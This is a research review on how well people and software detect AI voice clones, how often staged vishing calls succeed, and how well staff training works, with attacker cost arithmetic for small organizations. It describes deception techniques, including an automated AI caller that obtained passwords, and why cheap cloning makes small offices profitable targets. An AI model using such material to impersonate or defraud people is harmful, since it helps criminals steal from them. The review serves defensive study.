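Most reports of a cloned voice depend on someone, such as a mother or a sheriff, who thought they recognized the voice. Researchers can test such judgments because they know which of their recordings are real. Some ask listeners whether two recordings come from the same person, and others ask whether a single recording is human or AI-generated. A treasurer who answers the phone normally considers only who is calling, because she has no reason to suspect that the mayor's voice is synthetic.

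### Whether a clone sounds like the same person

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 American volunteers with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person had spoken both. The clips in each pair contained different words, and the researchers did not tell listeners that any of the voices might be artificial.

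The median listener judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person in 83% of pairs, which the researchers round to 80%. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for recordings of two different people with similar voices, so the listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

The rate was much lower in a larger experiment, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), where listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time. The experiment collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, using clones from another commercial service, Cartesia.

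Clone quality probably explains little of the gap between 83% and 59%, because listeners in the larger experiment also had trouble with real speech. When they heard two real clips of one person from different interviews or podcasts, they answered "same" only 69% of the time, compared with 91% when both clips came from a single recording. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, each volunteer recorded every clip through one web application, probably with the same microphone in the same room, which would make the pairs easier to match.

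It is therefore fairer to compare clones with real recordings within each experiment. Replacing a real recording with a clone reduced "same" answers by 10 percentage points in one experiment and about 17 in the other. A clone matches a person's voice slightly less well than another real recording does, but people already expect a voice to vary a good deal between days and devices.

Some clones were much less convincing than others. For 26% of the clone pairs that Tang and Groh tested, most listeners said they were hearing two different people. A criminal preparing a voicemail can generate several versions and keep the best, so an average over all clones probably understates how convincing the chosen one will be.

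Accent also affects whether listeners think two voices belong to the same person. Santos, Kapadia and Feinberg (2025), in *Hearing people speak in different accents biases voice discrimination*, used voice conversion to combine eight people's voices with British, Polish and Chinese accents in English, then played pairs of the converted voices to 1,000 listeners. A shared accent made listeners about 10% more likely to hear two voices as one person. An impostor whose accent still differs from the target's after live voice conversion is therefore at a disadvantage, although the underlying voice influenced listeners' answers far more than the accent did.

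### Whether a clip is human or AI-generated

Barrington and colleagues asked 300 other people to label single clips as real or AI-generated, after playing them two examples of each. The listeners correctly labeled 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers' voices from about four minutes of audio each. Fifty listeners labeled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers were looking for "hyperrealism", an effect in which people judge AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real ones. They did not find it for voices overall, although listeners rated a few clones as more real than the original speakers.

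Generic AI voices, which do not imitate a specific person, were easier to spot than clones. Listeners labeled 41% of them as human, compared with 81% of the real voices in the same test. Results from generic voices are therefore a poor guide to how people will respond to a clone.

Both tests used the same real recordings, but listeners called 81% of them human when they were mixed with generic voices and only 62% when they were mixed with clones. Hearing convincing fakes made people doubt real speakers, so an office that teaches its staff to listen for clones should expect them to question more genuine callers too.

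Lavan and colleagues probably made the task harder by using short read sentences and removing breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and cloned voices. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, only six clips were classified correctly by every listener. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained mouth clicks, background noise and words such as "um".

*Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese* (López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested how speaking style affects listeners' ability to recognize clones. Its 28 Spanish listeners identified 71% of the clones that imitated Spanish celebrities in interviews, but only 51% of those that imitated audiobook readers. Cloning software has difficulty reproducing the many half-finished words and filled pauses in spontaneous speech. The listeners also did better in Spanish than in Japanese, which almost none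 of them knew.

Criminals can get similar results from free software. For *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), Gohsen, Libera and colleagues trained an open-source program on at least an hour of audio from each of four newsreaders. Thirty listeners aged 20 to 36 correctly identified 63% of the clones and 70% of the real clips. The researchers also reviewed 12 earlier experiments, in many of which accuracy was between 60% and 80%, though it was far lower in a few.

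### Measuring sensitivity with d′

Accuracy is a misleading measure of how well listeners can tell cloned voices from real ones because it also depends on their tendency to favor one answer. If half the clips are clones, someone who calls every clip human will score 50% without listening, by getting all the real voices right and all the clones wrong.

Psychologists separate ability from habit with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

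d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of clones that the listener labels as AI, and F is the share of real voices that the listener labels as AI. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A listener who labels 84% of the clones and 16% of the real voices as AI has a d′ of about 2. A listener who labels 84% of both as AI is very suspicious but has a d′ of 0, because they are just as likely to label a real voice as AI as they are a clone.

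Listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues had a hit rate of 60.8% and a false-alarm rate of 32.6%. Their d′, the difference between the z-scores of those two rates, was 0.27 − (−0.45), or about 0.7.

| Experiment | Clones called AI | Real voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
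| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, newsreaders | 63% | 30% | 0.9 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 71% | 23% | 1.3 |

The two values for Lavan and colleagues are their published averages over individual listeners. The other values are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages in the table. Even in the best result, 1.3, listeners missed more than a quarter of the clones and suspected nearly a quarter of the real speakers. Those listeners also had an advantage over victims because they heard both a real and a cloned version of every phrase during the session.

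### Voices reading scam scripts

Most of these experiments use neutral sentences, but Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four scam scripts for *Can You Tell It's AI?*, in which the caller claimed to represent a bank, a tax office, a lottery or a television game show. Two men and two stock AI voices read the scripts in calm and urgent versions, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two listeners labeled each clip as human, AI or uncertain. They were right 37.5% of the time, and their d′, a measure of how well they could distinguish human from AI voices, was close to zero.

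Those two results seem to contradict each other. If listeners have a d′ of zero and must choose between two labels, they should score about 50% on equal numbers of human and AI clips. For example, if they call 40% of each group AI, they will correctly label 40% of the AI clips and 60% of the human ones, which averages 50%. A score of 37.5% would need a d′ of around −0.6, which would mean that listeners could hear a difference but had the labels reversed.

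Accuracy was 37.5% because the researchers scored "uncertain" as a wrong answer. If d′ is exactly zero, listeners label the same share, a, of the AI clips and the human clips as AI. If they also answer "uncertain" for a share u of the human clips, they are right about a of the AI clips and 1 − a − u of the human clips, so their overall accuracy is (1 − u) ÷ 2. That equals 37.5% when u is 25%, so "uncertain" answers to about a quarter of the human clips would be enough to produce the result.

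The results for individual clips fit this explanation. Listeners labeled no AI clip as AI more than 44% of the time, and they labeled every human clip as AI at least 40% of the time, so they barely distinguished the two groups. Bhatti and colleagues describe their participants as "reliably worse than random guessing", but they compared the score with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and participants had three. The results better support the conclusion that these listeners could not tell the voices apart.

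That conclusion comes from a small experiment with two human speakers and two AI voices. The AI voices were stock voices that did not imitate anyone, so the experiment did not test whether a clone resembles a particular person. Listeners often followed a common rule of thumb and took an "um", a pause or a stumble as a sign of a real person, but this was unreliable here because the researchers had written the same hesitations into the script for both kinds of speaker. Participants who had taken some cybersecurity training did hardly better than the whole group, with 9.6 wrong answers out of 16 compared with 10.

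An employee who could always tell synthetic voices from human ones would still not know from the voice alone whether to trust a call. All 16 clips were scams, including the eight that people had recorded, so a listener who correctly judged the man from the "tax office" to be human would still have been hearing a scam. Legitimate organizations also use synthetic voices, and one participant labeled a clip as AI because a bank might well use such a voice for customer service.

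### Voices that the listener knows

An employee who gets a call from the boss knows that voice far better than most participants in these experiments knew the voices they heard. Lavan and colleagues used only unfamiliar speakers. Tang and Groh used celebrities, but listeners did not correctly name the person in 78% of trials.

The evidence conflicts on whether knowing a person's voice helps listeners recognize a clone of it. López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners after each interview clip whether they knew the celebrity's voice. Accuracy was 76.7% for familiar voices and 73.9% for unfamiliar ones, not a significant difference. But with 28 listeners and 20 Spanish interview clips, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers cite an earlier survey of 200 people in which accuracy was about 50% for unfamiliar voices and 80% for familiar ones.

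In an experiment in the review by Gohsen and colleagues, participants recognized a clone of a university professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time, even though they knew the real voice. That result comes from one voice, so it may reflect an unusually good clone. Knowing a lecturer or a television presenter is also different from having worked with someone for six years.

People seem to notice a difference when software clones a friend's voice. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. They asked 47 of these people and 47 strangers to rate clones and recordings for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. Those who knew the speaker rated the clone the same as or lower than the real recording. Strangers tended to rate the clone higher, perhaps because cloning software smooths out accents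 and mannerisms.

These ratings suggest that criminals may benefit from using a clone even if the victim has never heard the original voice. A resident who gets a voicemail in the cloned voice of a sheriff's captain may find it more trustworthy than the captain's real voice. Because these are only ratings, they don't show that a friend would have recognized the clone as a fake.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) comes closer to a real attack. Researchers staged scam calls to people in the cloned voice of a relative or friend, from a number the recipient trusted. The recipients found the combination highly persuasive. However, only seven pairs of people took part, and the researchers analyzed participants' accounts of the experience rather than measuring how often they detected a clone.

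### Phone lines, distraction and suspicion

Participants in listening experiments usually hear clean recordings, while traditional phone lines remove the highest and lowest frequencies and mobile networks compress what remains. This can remove signs that a voice is cloned and lets listeners attribute any remaining signs to the connection. Noise may even help the clone. According to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026), clones are more intelligible than real speech in noisy surroundings, although this does not mean they are harder to detect.

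Barrington and colleagues found that the amount of background noise, which listeners often mention as a clue, had no significant effect on how well people did. They recommend ignoring the noise, since phone calls contain all sorts of it, and concentrating on the qualities of the voice.

An employee may also be doing something else during the call. Gohsen and colleagues had participants watch a stream of digits as they listened and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66% with this extra task and 68% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the task was easy, and only 11 of the 30 participants found listening simpler without it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a treasurer would judge a voice when a supposed boss is demanding money before the bank closes.

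The most serious difference from real life is that participants in the human-or-AI tests know that some of the voices are fake. Without that warning, people have little reason to suspect a caller, so they may catch far fewer clones even if their hearing is just as good. Suppose an employee has the same d′ as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment, about 0.7, but trusts people enough to suspect only 1% of genuine callers. Under the standard model behind d′, the employee would catch only about 5% of the clones. The listeners in the experiment could catch 61% because they also suspected a third of the real voices.

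Conversation might help people recognize a cloned voice. In a follow-up test with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found median accuracy of 77% for unscripted clips and 57% for scripted ones. They suggest asking the caller open-ended questions to draw out longer, less predictable speech. This is sensible advice, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. A criminal using live voice conversion also speaks spontaneously, so the converted voice could contain natural hesitations. Open-ended questions may be more useful for finding out what the caller doesn't know.

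Training people to recognize synthetic speech has produced modest results. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment with English and Mandarin speech in which listeners caught 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In another experiment, undergraduates learned to listen for features such as pitch, pauses and breaths, and then did better on clips they had been unsure about. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to real and synthetic speech, but the listeners were no better at telling them apart. The researchers hope that more specialized training could teach people to use this difference, but offices can't rely on that yet.

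### Deepfake video

Experiments on recorded video have given mixed results. According to a summary by Barrington and colleagues, people did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking in some studies, but were at least 80% accurate with fabricated political speeches in others. Many viewers knew the politicians in those speeches well, so the words or delivery could give the fake away. Sun and colleagues report that viewers found the political deepfakes harder to detect when the voice came from text-to-speech software than when an actor performed it.

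These experiments are a reasonable guide to prepared footage like that in the Arup case, but a poorer one to live face swaps. On a live call, a viewer can try to disrupt the swap by asking the other person to turn sideways, but the criminal can also respond to doubts and blame a frozen picture on the connection.

### What detection software looks for

Engineers usually build a detector by training a program on many recordings labeled real or synthetic. Some detectors look for unnatural patterns in how a sound's frequencies change over time. Newer cloning systems leave fewer of these patterns, so Sun and colleagues argue that detectors should focus more on how people physically produce speech.

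A person's vowels depend on the position of their tongue and lips, and the size of their vocal tract helps make their voice distinctive. A cloning model trained to minimize its average error tends to produce speech closer to the average speaker's, so its output can sound human but lose details of the particular person's voice. It may also pronounce common words in the right accent but rare ones in a different accent. Software can measure such deviations in individual speech sounds even when they are too small for a listener to notice.

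A detector learns from the cloning systems that existed when its engineers collected the training recordings, and newer systems may make different mistakes. Phone compression can remove the traces the detector looks for, and noise can cover them or create patterns that resemble them. A detector that did very well on clean audio from familiar systems may therefore do much worse on a phone call.

Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in speaker-recognition software, which identifies who is talking. Systems that perform very well on a benchmark can do much worse when the recording conditions change.

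It is unclear whether software is better than people, even on recordings. Sun and colleagues describe one large comparison in which people and detectors tended to fail on the same types of fake. In another, several detectors mistook genuine speech for fake more often than people did, and missed some robotic or poor-quality fakes that people caught.

Unlike a detector, a voice-matching product compares a caller's voice with a stored sample of, say, the mayor's. Cloning software is designed to reproduce the features being compared. Tang and Groh warn that a bank's voice login would probably accept clones of a customer, including some that a human listener would reject. They tested 11 speech models and found that listeners were less likely to judge that a clone with a high similarity score was the same person than the pattern for real recordings predicted. A high score is therefore weaker evidence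 of a caller's identity when the voice may be synthetic.

### Why a 99% accurate detector is usually wrong

Suppose that one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice. An office buys a detector that catches 99% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. This is far better than any of the listeners, equivalent to a d′ of about 4.7. In a million calls, the results would be:

| | Cloned voice | Genuine voice | Total |
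|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or about 1%. The detector is good, but genuine calls outnumber clones by so much that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector's makers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one genuine call in 100 to about one in 10,000.

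An office that takes 40 calls on each of 250 working days receives 10,000 calls a year. It would get about 100 false alarms, or two a week, for each cloned call. A large bank could send every alarm to a specialist, but a town clerk would have to decide alone, probably while the caller was still talking. After months of nothing but false alarms, set off by the real mayor, contractors or residents, the clerk would have good reason to ignore the next one.

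Relying on the clerk's own judgment of the voice would be worse. If the clerk suspected genuine voices as often as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study did, the clerk would wrongly suspect about 3,260 real callers a year, and only one suspicion in roughly 5,400 would be correct.

In practice, alarms could be even less useful than the table suggests, because a detector identifies synthetic speech, not fraud. It may correctly flag the voice in a legitimate call, such as an automated appointment reminder or a call from someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a clone of their old voice. Checking every call would also require software to listen to everything residents or customers say. Barrington and colleagues raise this privacy problem and note that a detector would need exceptionally high accuracy to avoid both false alarms and a false sense of security.

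A larger share of the detector's alarms would be correct if the office checked only the riskiest calls. If one in 100 phone requests to change a supplier's bank details used a cloned voice, then in 10,000 such requests the same detector would catch 99 of the 100 clones and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 genuine calls, so half of its alarms would be correct. But a small office receives few of these requests, so an employee can call back to check each one without listening for signs of AI.

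A detector's alarm could still be a useful extra reason to stop a payment, but it is dangerous to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the caller is genuine. The 99% catch rate is an assumption, and a criminal who can obtain the same detector can keep changing a prepared voicemail until it passes. If the treasurer skips the callback because no alarm sounded, the office is less safe than before it bought the software.

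## Simulated attacks and staff training trials

An employee may suspect that a voice is fake and still do what the caller asks, or believe the voice and refuse because the request breaks a rule. Recognition tests therefore can't show how many people would give up a password or send a payment. Researchers have staged fraudulent calls to find out. Success rates ranged from about 7% to 100%, largely because the researchers asked different people for very different things.

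### Automated calls to a pretend secretary

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) used an automated AI caller named ViKing to phone 240 volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company, whose details they could look up during the calls. Each received three calls, two of them harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. In the other, the AI posed as the head of a partner company asking for the chief executive's direct number, IT support asking for the secretary's password, or a personnel officer asking for the secretary's Social Security number. The volunteers did not know that the callers were automated or that one was malicious. Volunteers complied if they gave out the requested information, all of which was fictitious.

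| What the researchers told volunteers | Volunteers who gave the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct phone numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A stronger warning, adding that phone scammers had already attacked the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

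Overall, 52% complied. The 77% in the first row overstates how careless the volunteers were, because nobody had told that group to keep anything confidential, and a helpful secretary might well give a business partner the chief executive's number. But when the AI asked 20 people in that group for a password, 14 gave it. In the group given the strongest warning, 6 of 20 did. The volunteers heard these warnings minutes before the calls, so the results show how well people follow a fresh instruction but not whether they would remember it a month later.

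Some volunteers seem to have complied with a caller they knew to be a machine. After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% said they had realized it at once or after a few exchanges. If that is accurate, at least a third of volunteers both noticed an AI caller and gave away the information. Hindsight probably inflates the 82%, and some people may have noticed only on a later call. Volunteers who found the voices more realistic were more likely to comply, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

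Of the 116 failed attempts, 48 failed because the volunteer put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. These responses are less strict than calling back a number on file, but they still made the AI hang up.

### Calls that asked for real information

ViKing used stock voices and invented secrets, but in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson asked for real information. They phoned 186 students at the University of California, Irvine, who had agreed to receive a deceptive call within the next three months. Human callers posed as university office staff and used a campus number. Each asked for one piece of personal information, and 31% of the students gave it.

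That average depends heavily on the mix of requests. When the caller asked for an email address, which was usually in the public campus directory, 33 of 44 students gave it. Only one of the 58 students asked for a Social Security number did so. By contrast, when the AI asked ViKing volunteers for a Social Security number, half gave the fictitious one, including 8 of the 20 who had received the strongest warning. The two groups differed in other ways, but it is easier to give away a fictitious number than one's own.

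In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tested 644 people in the Chicago area without warning them. The participants had an average age of almost 86 and were already taking part in a long-term study of aging. A caller from an invented government agency told them about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits file. The researchers counted 106 people, or 16.4%, as "conversions", which estimates the success rate a criminal would get from a list of phone numbers. Among the 203 people who spoke to the caller, the rate was 52%, which estimates the risk once a conversation begins.

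"Conversion" is also a broad category, because it includes people who talked to the caller without showing skepticism. About 12% of all participants gave personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

Caller ID may matter more than the voice in a scam call. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) sent recorded scam messages to 3,000 staff phone numbers at Arizona State University without telling the staff about the study. They varied the voice's accent and gender, the story and the caller's details. They single out false caller ID as a factor that significantly helped trick people into entering Social Security digits.

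### Why one experiment finds 7% and another 100%

*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (Omer and Pöhn, 2026) reports the lowest rate, but its participants received no calls. Twelve people in Munich viewed screenshots of messages, listened to short recordings and said whether they would respond. They said yes to 6.6% of the vishing recordings, 48.3% of the phishing emails and 53.3% of the emails that addressed the recipient by name.

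These figures are poor evidence that phone fraud works less well than email. The 6.6% is four "yes" answers out of 60, which could all have come from one person. The scenarios also favored email, since four of the five messages claimed to come from Google, Amazon, PayPal or Netflix, companies that usually write to their customers. One participant objected that a call "should be sent as an email". The remaining scenario, in which a company's finance chief urgently wants someone to open a report, is closer to business email compromise. In that scenario, one person said they would respond to the call and three said they would respond to the ordinary email. The calls were also recordings, which can't answer objections or keep someone on the line, and participants were predicting their own behavior, which people may do badly.

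In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), all 14 participants complied without hesitation with every request made in a cloned voice. They were computer science students who had joined a video call for what they thought was an interview about speech recognition and privacy. One interviewer spoke normally, while the other used clips of a clone of their own voice to ask about the students' habits, ask them to open a website and request personal information.

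The clone was probably not very good. In a separate survey in *Hello, It's Me*, listeners rejected half of the imitations that the same software made of unfamiliar speakers. The students were likely convinced mostly by the setting, because they had signed up to answer questions and a genuine researcher was on the call. Half of them did not know the cloned interviewer's voice at all, and only two knew it very well. The researchers had no comparison group that heard only real voices, so the clone's contribution to the 100% result is unknown.

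The recipient's role matters too. A secretary is supposed to help callers, and a treasurer is supposed to pay when someone with authority tells her to. Unlike a study volunteer, she also risks annoying her boss if she refuses. None of these experiments put participants in the position of a treasurer who gets a payment order from a mayor she knows, so their rates don't estimate her risk.

### A leaflet tested with phone calls

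Training trials that use phone calls are rare. *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016) describes one at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, in which four students phoned 48 academic staff. The students said the employee's computer was sending spam and asked the employee to download and run a program. One or two weeks earlier, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a reminder to verify all requests.

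Of the 26 employees in the untrained group, 12 (46%) ran the program. One of the 11 employees tested a week after the leaflet (9%) ran it, but six of the 11 tested after two weeks (55%) did. The 40% in University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) matches the combined rate for all three groups, so it is not a rate for untrained staff.

A leaflet may well help briefly, but this trial can't establish that its effect disappears between the first week and the second. The researchers chose departments at random to receive the leaflet, but then put anyone who did not remember it in the untrained comparison group. The trained groups therefore included only people who remembered it. Each trained group also had only 11 people, so one employee changes the rate by nine percentage points.

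Harris and colleagues found no sign that the effect of a warning faded over a longer period. Among students who had agreed to receive a scam call, 30% complied when called one to two months later and 32% when called two to three months later. However, the effect could have faded within the first month, and the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

Bullée concludes in *Psychological manipulation*, a CREST article for practitioners, that a single round of training is not enough and that repeating the same message doesn't work. A student thesis, *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, pooled experiments from 2015 to 2021 and found an average benefit of half a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained person would do better than about 69% of untrained people.

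### A year of phishing emails

Much larger trials have used email. For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails over 12 months to over 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group. Employees knew about the tests but not when one would arrive. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded an attachment or submitted information had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

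Training may have caused this fall, but the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. Some emails were also far more tempting than others. A fake notification from work-tracking software fooled 36% of recipients, while a fake delivery notice fooled nobody. A run of emails that were easier to spot could therefore lower the rate even if employees learned nothing. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on vacation.

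Tóth and colleagues also conclude that employees who failed a test and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. But they measured only that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail a second time, which could easily happen without training. If training had no effect and each employee received ten emails, with a 5.1% chance of failing each one (the average over the year), the probability of never failing would be 0.949¹⁰, or 59%, and the probability of failing exactly once would be 10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹, or 32%. Of the 41% who failed at all, 78% would fail only once.

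New employees provide slightly better evidence. During hiring periods, they made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures. They had been through fewer tests, but they also knew less about what a normal company email looks like.

Whether the course is compulsory may matter. Tóth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with more than 14,000 employees in which voluntary training after a click did not help and in some cases made people more susceptible.

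### When a training page may backfire

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large American university ran between 2016 and 2020. The records cover 19,341 employees and 192,840 emails. Anyone who clicked saw an educational page immediately but faced no penalty.

Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Much of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. It also raised the chance of reporting the next email by 0.8 points.

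They suggest that a friendly page can teach employees that clicking is harmless. Consistent with this, the increase was slightly larger among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page than among those who left within ten. The increase almost disappeared when the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and urged employees to report suspicious emails.

But everyone who clicked saw a page, so the records can't show what would have happened without one. The university did not assign the page designs at random either. The analysis is a good reason to test a training page before relying on it, but it doesn't prove that training makes employees worse.

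Neither email study shows how long a benefit lasts after training ends. Hydari and colleagues looked only at the next email, and the companies in the 12-month trial kept training their staff throughout.

### From email to phone

Email results probably carry over only partly to phone calls. Even between emails, Hydari and colleagues found that a previous click raised the chance of another by 11.1 percentage points when the two emails used identical persuasive tactics, but by only 4.1 points when they shared none. A phone call in the boss's voice is likely to differ even more from the emails employees practiced on.

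An employee can examine the link in an email or ask a colleague before answering, but a caller expects a reply within seconds. Clicking a link also takes only a moment, while sending a wire takes several steps, each of which gives the employee a chance to reconsider. A company that halves its click rate in phishing tests therefore can't assume it has halved its risk of paying an impostor.

A habit of checking requests should transfer to other channels better than a list of visual clues, because it does not depend on how the request arrives. None of these email trials tested this.

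### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have measured how often people obey a clone of their own manager's or relative's voice. *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, a small study, staged calls in the cloned voices of relatives and friends but did not measure how often people complied.

Researchers could run such a trial ethically if they obtained consent in advance, as Harris and colleagues did. Ethics boards have approved scam calls without specific consent, but explaining the deception to participants afterward can be delayed. The pandemic disrupted the sessions Yu and colleagues had planned for this purpose, and they were still under way when the results appeared almost two years later.

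In the missing trial, employees would agree to receive a deceptive request at work within the next three months. They could decline or withdraw without their employer knowing, and the employer would see only group results. Managers would separately agree to have their voices cloned and would approve the exact words used. Only the researchers would hold the clones, which they would delete afterward.

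Each employee would get the same voice message from the same company number, asking for a change to a supplier's bank details. The supplier would be fictitious, and the payment system would block any transfer to it. The researchers would randomly assign each employee to hear the manager's cloned voice, a stranger claiming to be the manager, or a recording of the real manager. Employees would count as complying if they saved the new details without checking. The researchers would also count callbacks, questions to colleagues and reports.

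Comparing compliance with the clone to compliance with the stranger would show how much the likeness adds, and comparing it to compliance with the real manager would show how much noticing a fake protects employees. If almost everyone obeyed the real manager without checking, the organization would have a problem that better listening could not fix. Employees who had consented in advance would probably be more careful, so comparisons between the groups would be more informative than the compliance rates themselves.

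To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 35% compliance, the trial would need about 170 employees in each group, or roughly 500 in total. It would need more if many of them shared a manager. Since a small town might supply only two or three people, researchers would have to recruit through an association of local governments or small businesses. A larger trial could have some employees practice callbacks a week, a month or three months before the simulated attack, to measure how long the effect of training lasts.

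No message would contain a threat or an emergency, and a researcher would explain the deception as soon as the employee acted on the request. The manager would confirm that nobody was in trouble. In a family version, a relative's cloned voice could ask for a code from a card the researchers had supplied. The researchers could not ethically imitate a kidnapped daughter, so the trial would leave out the panic that distress scams depend on.

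## Why organizations without security staff are exposed

Warnings about AI impersonation attacks often claim that small organizations face the most risk, but "risk" can mean several things. A village office may get fewer fraudulent calls than a bank and lose less money to them, yet still be worse off if a single theft takes a tenth of its budget and nobody pays it back. Multiplying four factors gives the loss an organization should expect in a year, as a share of its budget:

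expected loss = a × p × (L ÷ B) × (1 − r)

Here a is the chance of being attacked that year, p is the chance that the attack succeeds, L is the amount stolen, B is the annual budget and r is the share of the money recovered. Small organizations clearly lose a larger share of their budget (L ÷ B), and some recover less of the stolen money (r), depending on the country and their insurance. The evidence that criminals attack them more often (a) or deceive them more easily (p) is much weaker.

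### The attacker's arithmetic

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack only if the expected profit, pL − c, is positive, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, L is the amount gained if it does, and c is the cost of one attempt.

Suppose an attempt has a 1% chance of stealing $50,000, so it brings in $500 on average. If researching the office and hiring a good mimic costs $2,000, the criminal loses $1,500 per attempt. If software does the same work for $50, the criminal gains $450.

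| Amount at stake | Average profit if an attempt costs $2,000 | Average profit if an attempt costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | −$1,500 | $450 |
| $5 million | $48,000 | $49,950 |

The company with $5 million at stake was worth attacking at either cost. The criminal breaks even when L equals c ÷ p, which is $200,000 at the higher cost and $5,000 at the lower one. Cheaper impersonation therefore matters most to organizations with between $5,000 and $200,000 at stake, which were not worth a tailored attack before.

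Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, developed this kind of reasoning before cheap voice cloning existed. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to its cost. Mass phishing is scalable, but a fraud that needs research or conversation for each victim is not. His earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that criminals who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth more than average and whose wealth is visible to outsiders.

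If this is right, many small offices have escaped tailored fraud because they weren't worth the effort, not because they were well defended. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes a similar point about hacking, where tailoring an attack to each victim has traditionally taken a lot of human labor. Language models that read council minutes and voice clones that replace human impersonators both reduce that labor. Local governments also publish their budgets and contracts, so their money is unusually visible for their size.

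Criminals also spend money on targets who would never pay. Suppose one office in 10,000 would fall for a request for $50,000. At $2,000 an attempt, the criminal needs one success in 25 to break even, so the chosen offices must be 400 times as likely to pay as the average office. At $50 an attempt, one success in 1,000 is enough, and they need to be only ten times as likely. Herley uses medical testing to show how hard it is to sort targets this well. A positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. A signal of that strength would be good enough for the $50 attack but far too weak for the $2,000 one.

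Cheap attacks can become unprofitable once people notice them. Herley points out that mass attacks alert defenders and attract competing criminals. If every town clerk had received three fake calls from the mayor, the success rate might fall from 1% to 0.05%, and the $50 attempt would lose $25 on average.

### Moving the stolen money

An important objection to this arithmetic is that moving the stolen money may be harder than persuading the victim. Banks can reverse many transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form that is harder to reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. Herley therefore argues that the difficulty of recruiting mules, rather than of stealing passwords, limits bank-password theft. Even a thief with a convincing voice clone needs a mule's account to receive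 a treasurer's wire.

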